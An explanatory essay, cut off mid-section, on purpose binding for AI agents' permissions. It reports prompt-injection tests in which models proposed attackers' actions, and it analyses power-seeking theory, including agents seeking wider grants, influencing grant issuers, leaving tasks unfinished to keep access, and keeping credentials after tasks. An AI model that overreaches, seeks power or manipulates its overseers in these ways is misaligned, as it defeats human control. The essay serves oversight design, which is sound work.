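# Purpose binding as a way to keep capable AI agents from accumulating power

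## What purpose binding is and what it is meant to prevent

Purpose binding is a rule for giving permissions to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by choosing and taking actions with tools such as a database, an email account or a command line. An agent gets a permission only for a declared purpose, may use it only for that purpose, and loses it when the work is done. The rule combines older ideas from data-protection law, which restricts what organisations may do with personal data, and computer security, which restricts what programs may do with files and machines. It appeals to people who worry that capable agents will acquire more money, access, computing power and influence than their tasks need, because such things help with nearly any goal (a claim known as instrumental convergence).

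Suppose a firm rents a few hundred servers from a cloud provider, some of which sit idle, and tells an agent to cut the bill by 10%. The agent only needs to read the billing and usage records and stop machines that nobody uses. But it could find uses for much more access. Administrator rights would let it resize machines in every department without asking each one. The purchasing account would let it commit the firm to a year of capacity in advance, which providers sell at a discount. A login credential that stays valid after the task would let it come back next quarter and check that the savings had held.

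None of this is sinister, and a busy manager might well approve all of it. But by the end, the bill is 10% lower and the firm has an agent that can spend its money, change who has access to what, and log in next year. If power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, this agent has gained power that its task didn't require. Accumulation is the growth of such unneeded power over time, and purpose binding is an attempt to stop it.

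### Permissions, lists and capabilities

A permission is the ability to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading the billing records or stopping a test server. A grant is the act or record that gives an agent its permissions, with any conditions on them. A fragment of the firm's permissions might look like this:

| | Cost agent | Finance clerk | Site engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
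| Billing records | read | read | none |
| Test servers | stop | none | start, stop, resize |
| Purchasing account | none | spend | none |

A computer system can store this table in two ways. It can keep each row with its resource as an access control list, which records who may do what to the resource and which the system checks after identifying the requester. Or it can split the table into columns and give each holder its own entries as capabilities. In security, a capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it; the term does not refer to skill. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such designs, traces the term to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in their plan for a hypothetical operating system that would run many programs at once.

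Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, use the same row-and-column picture to argue that tokens suit AI agents better than lists do. Agents may be short-lived, and they need to pass parts of a job to one another without a central authority updating every list. But tokens are hard to revoke. Subramanian and Sengupta concede that revocation may be impossible if a service can validate a token entirely offline, so they would rather have services check online and accept the delay.

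An agent's column shows all the access it holds, so that is where to watch for accumulation. A firm that relies on access control lists has to search every list to find this total.

### The confused deputy

Capabilities also solve a problem that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save these statistics, staff gave the compiler permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing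 information was lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and its user's, and that the system had no way to mark which one a given write relied on. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler holds one token for the statistics file and the user supplies another for the output file. A user who has no token for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write to it.

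AI agents are especially easy to trick into misusing their authority, because they take instructions in ordinary language and read a lot of text that other people wrote. Suppose someone has written in a server's description field that the cost review requires adding a certain account to the administrators. If the cost agent has administrator rights and treats the note as an instruction, an outsider can use the firm's authority to make that account an administrator. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested such planted instructions on two open models in office workflows such as sorting email and summarising contracts. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and the other in 44.

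From the firm's side, a confused deputy overreaches even though it isn't gathering power for itself, because it acts outside the authority given by its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts). Permissions are an attractive place to put a control because the control works the same way whether the overreach began with an attacker, a mistake or the agent's own aims.

### Least privilege and the guard at the door

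The standard advice on how much access to grant is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. Under this principle, the cost agent may only read the bills and stop idle machines.

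Purpose binding needs something to enforce it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. Their rule of complete mediation requires the guard to check every access to every object. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. Security engineers call the guard a reference monitor. For an AI agent, it is a component outside the agent that checks every action against the grants before the action happens.

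The word "outside" matters because many agents get their limits as text. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user of a computer. They compare the software that runs the model to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to everything else. They studied OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants, which have access to a user's files and accounts and keep their security guidance in text files that the model reads. Text that arrives later can override that guidance. In all four agents they tested, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text.

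A line in the agent's prompt telling it to use billing records only for cutting costs is an instruction the agent can ignore, not purpose binding. In an experiment by Tran-Truong and colleagues, the models proposed nearly every action the attacker wanted, but an external monitor blocked all of them.

### Where the idea of purpose comes from

Least privilege refers to "the job" but doesn't require anyone to define it. That requirement comes from data protection law. West Germany's 1983 census law let officials use census answers to correct the civil registers and pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* struck down those provisions but allowed the census to go ahead with extra safeguards.

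The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act* held that when the state compels people to hand over personal data, the legislature must specify precisely what the data may be used for. The data must be suitable and necessary for those purposes, and nobody may stockpile identifiable data for purposes not yet defined. The German term for such a limit is *Zweckbindung*, literally "purpose binding", which the decision gives alongside the English "purpose limitation".

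The Court also refused to treat any data as insignificant, because a computer can link a trivial record to others to form a profile of a person. The same applies to permissions. Reading server names and opening support tickets each look harmless, but not when one agent can do both and knows whom to ask for what. The Court made an exception for statistics, which serve many tasks that no one can list in advance. It held that a strict purpose limit would not work for them and required other protections, including confidentiality and early anonymisation. An agent with a standing job such as "keep our cloud costs under control" seems closer to the census than to a tax return, because its tasks are also hard to list in advance.

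The modern rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Nearby clauses limit the data to what the purposes require and forbid keeping it in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require. The regulation is looser than purpose binding in one respect, because it allows new uses that are close enough to the original purposes to be compatible with them.

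PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance on the regulation, explains the rule as a limit on power. Holding data gives an organisation power over the people the data describes, and the declared purpose limits how much of that power is justified. Use beyond the purpose "permits rogue controllers to accumulate power", for instance by combining data from separate activities or keeping it after the need has passed. PANELFIT also describes how data use can exceed its purpose without a rogue controller, through function creep, in which a system gains features over time and drifts past its original purpose without anyone noticing.

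Computer scientists turned the legal idea into a check that a database could run. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, attach intended purposes to each piece of data, some allowed and some prohibited, and require every query to carry an access purpose. A request for customer names might end with the words "FOR marketing". The purposes form a tree, with general ones at the top and special ones below. Let $A^*$ be the allowed purposes plus everything beneath them in the tree, and let $P^*$ be the prohibited purposes plus everything beneath or above them. The database releases the data for an access purpose $p$ only if

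$$p \in A^* \quad \text{and} \quad p \notin P^*.$$

Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits the broader purposes above it, so that nobody can get around the prohibition by naming one of those instead. Suppose a customer allows every use except marketing by third parties. A query "FOR marketing" fails because marketing in general includes marketing by third parties, but a query for direct marketing by the company itself succeeds. The standard journal reference for the model is Byun and Li's *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems* (2008).

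The weak point is where $p$ comes from. Byun and colleagues considered having users state it, registering each application with a fixed purpose, and inferring it from context such as a person's job and the time of day. They chose to let users state it, left validation to later work, and acknowledged that this approach requires complete trust in the users. The firm lacks that trust in an AI agent that might seek more than its task needs. An agent that writes its own purposes could truthfully request the purchasing account "FOR cost reduction".

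### The four parts of purpose binding

Applied to an agent's actions as well as to data, purpose binding has four parts. In the cloud-bill example they look like this:

1. **A declared purpose.** The firm, not the agent, writes down what the grant is for: cutting next month's cloud bill by 10% by stopping idle test servers.
2. **Permissions derived from the purpose.** The agent may read billing and usage records and stop test servers. It gets no administrator rights and no purchasing account, since the purpose as written needs neither.
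3. **A check at each use.** Before each action, a reference monitor confirms that the operation, the resource and the stated purpose all fall within the grant.
4. **Expiry.** The grant ends when the bill has come down by 10% or at the end of the month, whichever is sooner, and the credential stops working with it.

Published designs for AI agents cover these parts unevenly. *DelegateGuard* comes close to covering them all. Each grant lists its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. The grant also limits how far the holder can pass it on, always with the same rights or fewer. The monitor refuses an action if any of these doesn't match. Grants in the prototype have no expiry date, although Tran-Truong and colleagues note that a deployment could add one. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a signed token ties an agent,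 an action and a resource to a declared intent, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.

*AgentBound* (2025) uses a purpose differently. It gives each tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, a manifest with a list of permissions and a short English description of the server's purpose. The description is meant to help a human reviewer and may well lead them to reject a bad manifest. But the software enforces only the permissions, so a vague or wrong description would change nothing at run time.

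Even an enforced purpose restricts an agent less at the moment of use than one might expect. *DelegateGuard* represents purposes as strings arranged like file paths, so an action labelled `cloud-costs/stop-idle` falls under a grant for `cloud-costs`. The monitor can compare these labels, but it can't check whether stopping a particular server will save money. Most of the restraint comes from limits on operations and destinations that someone derived from the purpose beforehand, and Tran-Truong and colleagues state that their monitor cannot fix a policy that is too broad.

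### Roles, least privilege and a stated purpose

Many firms would first try role-based access control, which attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to users. They might make the cost agent an "infrastructure operator", a role with every permission an operator needs over a year, including starting, stopping and resizing every machine, reading every bill, and perhaps placing orders. The agent's job requires only a fraction of these permissions, but it keeps them all until somebody remembers to remove the role.

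Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe the same mismatch for the standing permissions on an application's credentials. An organisation may have good reasons to let an assistant read, export, create and delete records, but a user who asks to see last month's records has given it no reason to export them. Their system therefore issues a short-lived certificate for each request, which can narrow the standing permissions but never widen them. With reference certificates, their measure of excess exposure fell from 1 to 0. In full runs with language models in the loop, the system still accepted unsafe authority at rates between 9% and 27%, though only as drafts that never ran. Zhu and Wang say the main remaining bottleneck is the precision of the certificates, so the difficulty is again in deriving permissions rather than checking them.

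Least privilege is closer to purpose binding. Applied strictly, it would already deny the cost agent the purchasing account. Purpose binding is roughly least privilege with the job written down, but writing the job down changes some cases. Suppose the agent copies billing figures that show which departments have money to spare into a message to another agent, to use in bargaining over servers. A plain permission check would allow this if the agent may read bills and send messages, but a purpose-bound grant can limit where billing data goes.

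Or suppose that in the second week the agent reports that stopping idle machines will save only 6%, and that a discount on advance purchases would cover the rest. The job has turned into buying capacity, and the least privilege for *that* job includes the purchasing account. With "by stopping idle test servers" on record, the request falls outside the purpose and someone has to decide on it. (Had the firm written only "cut the bill by 10%", the agent could argue that the purchasing account was covered all along.)

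### Damage or accumulation

Saltzer and Schroeder defended least privilege because it limits damage, whereas PANELFIT's case for purpose limitation is that it withholds power. Limiting the damage an agent can do with each grant may not stop it from gaining power. Suppose the firm gives the agent a properly bound grant for the cloud bill, then one for renegotiating software licences, then ten more over the year. No single grant allows much harm, and every one expires. The agent may still keep what the grants produced, such as notes on how the firm's systems fit together, a scheduled job it set up to stop servers at night, or a record of good work that makes the next approval quicker.

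Some grants will also overlap, and two together can allow what neither allows alone. Firms have long dealt with this problem among employees through separation of duties, which divides sensitive operations so that no one can complete them alone. But a monitor that compares each action only with its own grant doesn't track what the grants allow in combination. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 primary sources and identified two principal gaps still open: bounds on aggregation and enforcement at run time.

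Under purpose binding, an agent loses its permissions every time a task ends, whereas a standing role would let it keep them. The rule against grants without a purpose also excludes the most obvious form of accumulation, in which an agent asks for access because it might be useful later. The case for purpose binding as a safeguard against power-seeking depends on whether these measures are enough to limit accumulation itself, or only the damage an agent can do within one task.

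## Why an agent might gather power, and how to tell that it is doing so

Besides mistakes and intruders, purpose binding may have to deal with agents that stand to gain from having more access than their tasks need. The argument that agents will often be in this position goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

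In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the standard statement of instrumental convergence. He said that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Much of the later dispute is about whether we can infer what an agent will do from what would help it.

### A measure of power

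Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and a set of actions that move an agent between them. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. An optimal policy maximizes total reward over time, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

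On their definition, an agent has power in a state if it could do well from there at a wide range of goals. To measure this, they take many reward functions, work out what an optimal policy would collect under each, and average the results. For a state $s$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions,

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

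Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy collects under the reward function $R$, starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A permanently shut down agent stays in one state, so its POWER is the average reward of that state.

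POWER measures an agent's position, not its desires, because it averages over goals the agent doesn't have. The cost agent has more POWER when it has access to the purchasing account, even if it never considers buying anything.

### One outcome or three

Suppose the cost agent has to choose between two accounts and can't switch afterwards. With the reporting account, the only possible outcome is a report on the bill. With the operator account, the agent can bring about one of three outcomes by stopping idle machines, resizing busy ones, or moving work to a cheaper region. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might treat the rewards of the four outcomes as independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

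The chance that $n$ such rewards all fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the largest has expected value $n/(n+1)$. The best reward behind the reporting account is therefore 1/2 on average, and the best behind the operator account is 3/4. (These are also the POWER of the two positions if the agent reaches an outcome in one step and stays there.) Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind the operator account with probability 3/4. This probability reflects the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. The agent knows its goal and picks the outcome it likes most.

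The uniform distribution isn't essential. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the largest reward behind the operator account. Turner and colleagues prove general results in much the same way. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, with the states relabelled, then swapping the labels turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So among all the relabelled versions of a goal, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

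Binding the operator account to the purpose of stopping idle machines removes its other two outcomes. Each account then leads to one outcome with an expected reward of 1/2, and each is the better choice half the time, so the preference for the operator account disappears.

Then add one more action, "obtain a wider grant", which restores resizing and moving:

| | Expected best reward, reporting account | Expected best reward, operator account | Chance that the best outcome needs the operator account |
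|---|---|---|---|
| No binding | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Binding | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Binding, with a wider grant on request | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Purpose binding limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't change what the agent would gain by doing more. An agent that wanted to resize machines could once do so by picking an account that allowed it. Under purpose binding, it has to persuade a manager to grant the permission, so it now has a reason to seek influence over whoever issues the grants.

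Half of all agents gain nothing by asking for the wider grant, because their best outcome is either the report or stopping idle machines. The chance to ask raises the expected best reward from 2/3 (the best of two outcomes) to 4/5 (the best of four). If asking reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, the share of agents that gain from it falls from 50% to about 27%. The rules for approving wider grants matter a good deal because they determine the size of this reduction.

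An expiring grant can also give an agent a reason to leave its task unfinished. Turner and colleagues show that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down has only one state left. Losing a grant also reduces an agent's options, though less severely. The cost agent's grant ends once it reaches its 10% target, so if it has some further use for its permissions, it has an incentive to stop at 9.9%. The end-of-month deadline limits how long it can keep them by doing so.

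But gaining more power isn't always the best choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3, so for most goals in that environment the extra power isn't worth pursuing. Similarly, an agent that can stop idle machines today may have no reason to spend a week obtaining the right to buy new ones.

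### Trained agents and perfect ones

Real agents are rarely optimal, and they can usually observe only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They ask whether a way of making decisions is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. In their example, the video game Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player survives and reaches a cherry, or the player survives and reaches an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these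 endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and survival is best in the other four.

This result doesn't require the decision-maker to maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. The rule walks into the ghost only if the number is 1, so it survives on five of the six settings. Their theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always walks into the ghost, because no setting would make that rule avoid it.

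Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room under any reward, so nobody can direct it towards outcomes in other rooms. Go-Explore is much better at exploring, and people could probably direct it towards almost any of those outcomes. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive *because* people can direct them towards many outcomes.

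This is awkward for a firm that wants one agent for everything. An agent that can take on any job in the company has the flexibility that the theorem requires, while a script that can only stop idle machines isn't retargetable in any worrying way. The firm could avoid some of the problem by using such a script wherever one is enough.

However, what holds in most settings may not hold in the settings that training produces, as Turner himself has pointed out. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a trained agent needn't care about the reward used to train it. Such an agent wouldn't seize the button that issues rewards if training had never reinforced thoughts of doing so. On his website, TurnTrout, he describes the focus on optimal policies as misleading for alignment and considers the work on retargetability more applicable to realistic agents. But the retargetability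 theorem also counts settings and doesn't account for how likely each one is, and developers don't choose training methods by shuffling rewards at random.

### When seeking power pays

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith lists conditions that must hold before an agent seeks power in ways that people didn't intend. Some of these conditions concern agency. The agent must be able to make plans and choose between them, its behaviour must come from those plans, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider a plan that involves taking power, which many agents might never do.

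The agent must also care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and over a period long enough to acquire power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

Carlsmith expects agents to meet these conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want assistants that can run a week-long project, and such an assistant needs plans, persistence and some concern for results. He is less sure about his last condition, that seeking power must be the rational choice overall and not just something the agent has *some* reason to do.

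He illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50-50 chance of succeeding, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under another name. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job.

We can put this comparison in one line, though the notation isn't Carlsmith's. Let $p$ be the chance of success. Let $G$ be what the power is worth to the agent, less its dislike of what it must do to get it. Let $F$ be how bad a failed attempt would be, and $S$ the value of the best plan that stays within its authority. The agent does better by seeking power if

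$$pG - (1-p)F > S.$$

With $G = 20$, $F = 10$ and $S = 5$, the attempt is worth making when $p$ is above 1/2. A reference monitor that blocks unauthorised actions lowers $p$. A quick and fair way to ask for more permissions raises $S$, and at $S = 8$ the agent would need a $p$ above 0.6. Binding mostly leaves $G$ alone. (If wider grants expire too, the agent has less time to use them, which lowers $G$ somewhat.)

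Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which shapes what an agent can do, from motivation control, which shapes what it wants. He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on extreme versions of each. Societies prevent crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it's wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly if the other also prevents some crime. Purpose binding is a form of option control, so on this view it is worth having even if it leaves some routes to power open, provided the agent is also somewhat reluctant to use them.

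This works less well as agents become more capable. If an agent could easily get what it wanted by many routes, $p$ would be close to 1 and fear of failure would hardly deter it. Its scruples would also matter less, since it could look for a route that didn't violate them. Even a weak interest in power might then be enough to make it seek power. Carlsmith thinks people should try to avoid building an agent in that position, and a firm that relies on binding has the same reason to keep every agent far from it.

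### Wider grants and different grants

Tarsney (2025) asks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* how much anyone can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He pictures the future as a decision tree in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

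To represent ignorance about goals, he considers a random agent, whose values for the outcomes come from a random draw. The draw must favour no outcome over any other and must rule out no pattern of values in advance, and the agent must care about something. Tarsney then compares four senses in which one position can offer more power than another:

| Sense of "more power" | What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
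|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries of the weaker position, and others | More than half the time |
| Interiority | All the lotteries of the weaker position, with room to spare in every direction | Almost always |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | More than half the time |

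A wider grant of permissions is a case of inclusion if the agent keeps all its old permissions and gives up nothing else to get the new ones, and if the new ones make new lotteries possible. Resources that help with every goal, such as Tarsney's examples of money, energy and computing power, come closer to interiority. Tarsney also shows that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain power in either sense.

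He also shows that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose, which is just as useful to someone who issues permissions. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two abilities. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

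An agent that would accept any outcome except one disaster prefers the veto, because it rules the disaster out, while the boost leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1/3 under the veto. Which ability is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants.

So the theory gives us reason to be suspicious when an agent's permissions only ever grow, but it is much less useful for judging a swap of one permission for another. If the cost agent proposes to give up its right to stop servers in exchange for the right to resize them, someone will have to think about what it could do with each right.

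Tarsney expects power-seeking to be most predictable in an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. With most goals, an agent would do best to seek such power unless doing so had serious downsides or the alternative was already very good. On this theory, power-seeking is far less predictable in a world where many parties hold power and grabbing more is risky. Besides blocking particular actions, binding helps keep each agent in that kind of world, where seeking power is often not worthwhile.

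An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Similarly, the cost agent's right to read the billing records takes no power from the finance clerk. But if the agent reserves half the firm's spare servers, other people can't use them.

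### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful and denies that this gets the larger argument very far. He separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

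Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that AI agents would likely pursue goals such as power to a catastrophic degree. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this claim.

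He points out that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that an agent might do both to save the whales. He then asks what would happen if a designer replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. If having more options attracts agents, most of them should go to Dreamland, and the danger has an easy fix. If a clever agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

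Thorstad also doubts that swapping an agent's goals reveals much about how it will behave with the goals it has. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, so swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime than before. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of his argument, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who presumably use some judgement when they choose what to reward.

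The Dreamland objection weakens the option-counting example above, which assumes that the three outcomes behind the operator account differ from one another as much as they differ from the report. The objection is weaker when a wider grant contains the old one, because Tarsney's result on inclusion doesn't rely on counting options. It requires only that the agent loses nothing by accepting the wider grant and may gain something it values more. But an agent whose present grant already covers its aims would gain nothing, so the theory gives it no reason to ask for a wider one.

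The objection about swapped goals is harder to answer. Tarsney concedes that he hasn't shown that real agents' goals will be anything like random. Part of his reply is that if developers can't be confident of removing a default tendency before they deploy an agent, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power is more than enough to worry about. He leaves open how hard it will be to remove such tendencies.

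Thorstad is more optimistic, because language models understand moral reasons well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. This is good evidence that the model could recognise an atrocity when asked about one, but weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in the middle of a long job, when nobody asks and gaining extra access looks like diligence. Experiments on overreach, which give agents tools and a chance to exceed their authority, test that behaviour more directly.

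Purpose binding is useful even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false. An agent that persuades someone to give it access to a purchasing account is a problem for the firm whether or not its successors could take over the world, and a modest version of Goal Pursuit covers that case. If Thorstad is right, the main reasons for binding are mistakes, hijacked agents and ordinary overreach, and a firm shouldn't accept huge delays to prevent a takeover. If Turner and Tarsney are closer to the truth, the people who issue grants should expect agents to keep pressing for more, however well the monitor works.

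### Signs of accumulation

A firm can't calculate the POWER of its cost agent. To do so, it would have to list every state its systems could be in, work out the best policy for each possible goal, and decide how likely each goal was. Tarsney's negative result suggests that no other general-purpose score would settle every comparison either. It is more practical to watch several signs separately and compare each with what the agent's current purpose requires.

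If $H_t$ is the set of permissions that an agent holds during task $t$, and $N_t$ is the set that the task needs, the excess is

$$E_t = H_t \setminus N_t,$$

the permissions in $H_t$ that are not in $N_t$. A non-empty $E_t$ on one occasion may just mean that an administrator was in a hurry. If the excess grows from task to task, the agent is accumulating permissions, whatever the reason. Suppose the firm reviews the cost agent after three successive tasks and finds this:

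| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions beyond what the task needed | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Credentials that still worked a week after the task ended | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Permissions the agent could pass to other agents | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unused server-hours reserved in its name | 0 | 40 | 300 |

**Breadth of permissions** is the easiest sign to see and to misread. The Dreamland objection applies here too, because two hundred permissions to read similar log files may add less power than one permission to edit the list of administrators. A reviewer should ask what each new permission lets the agent do that it couldn't do before, alone or combined with the permissions it already has. Someone other than the agent must write the record of $N_t$, for the same reason that the firm writes the purpose.

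**Persistence after the task** includes credentials that still work, scheduled jobs that still run, and tasks that never quite finish. An agent that can still act can pursue almost any goal more easily, so this sign is closely related to the theorems about shutdown. It is also easy to test for. A week after the task ends, an administrator can try the agent's old credentials and look for processes that the agent started. Some leftovers are legitimate, such as a job that stops idle servers at night, which the firm may well want to keep. Any such job should have a human owner and a purpose of its own.

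**The ability to pass permissions on** can make an agent's own record misleading. An agent may hold only three permissions but have set up six other agents with three each. If those grants don't end when the original one does, the other agents can continue the work after the first has lost all its access. A reviewer therefore has to count the permissions an agent has handed out and check whether the recipients can pass them on. The reviewer also has to count the right to create accounts or issue tokens, even if the agent has never used it.

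**Resources held in reserve** are the most ambiguous sign, because keeping a reserve is often good planning. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) describe two people taking a bus to the airport, one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, only that person can still catch the flight. They think a capable planner will predictably seek this kind of power, the ability to cope with surprises. They are much less sure that it will lead an agent to seize resources that people depend on.

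The reasonable size of a reserve depends on the task. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home doesn't need a contingency plan, as Levinstein and Rushing point out, whereas someone pursuing a distant goal does. An agent with one month and a list of idle servers is more like the person making a sandwich. It has little use for 300 spare server-hours, and the firm could fairly ask what they are for. An agent with a standing order to keep costs down for the next five years could give a decent reason for keeping them, which is one reason to be wary of standing orders.

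These signs don't reveal a motive, because a careless administrator, an outsider feeding the agent instructions and an agent with plans of its own could all produce the same table. The firm can learn more by removing the excess. If the next task goes just as well without it, the agent didn't need it. If the excess then comes back, the log should show who asked for it.

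## Writing a purpose and working out which permissions it needs

A manager who wants a smaller cloud bill might tell an employee to "keep our cloud costs under control". That is a reasonable instruction for a person, who knows roughly what the job includes. As the declared purpose of a grant it does very little, because a fair reader could derive almost any permission from it:

| Purpose as written | What a fair reader could derive from it |
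|---|---|
| Keep our cloud costs under control | Read bills and usage; stop, resize or move any server; buy capacity in advance; no end date |
| Cut next month's cloud bill by 10% | The same permissions, until the end of next month |
| Cut next month's cloud bill by 10% by stopping idle test servers | Read bills and usage; stop test servers; until the end of next month |

Each phrase added to the purpose limits the agent further. "By 10%" sets the point at which the work is done, "next month" sets when the permissions expire, and "by stopping idle test servers" means the agent doesn't need the purchasing account or administrator rights. Much of the protection therefore depends on how the firm words the purpose before the agent starts.

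### Ways to write a purpose

A sentence in ordinary language is the easiest way to state a purpose and the easiest for a manager to review. But software can't compare that sentence with an action unless a language model interprets it, so the limit is only as reliable as the model's interpretation.

A registered list makes everyone choose a purpose from a fixed set of labels. Zhu and Wang sort requests into ten classes, such as read, summarise, create, delete and export, and give each class an upper limit on permissions. An agent asked to summarise may read and rework records but never export or delete them. Labels are easy to check and audit, but each one covers very different tasks. "Delete" applies both to removing one duplicate and to emptying an archive, so Zhu and Wang's certificates also limit which records the agent may act on and how many.

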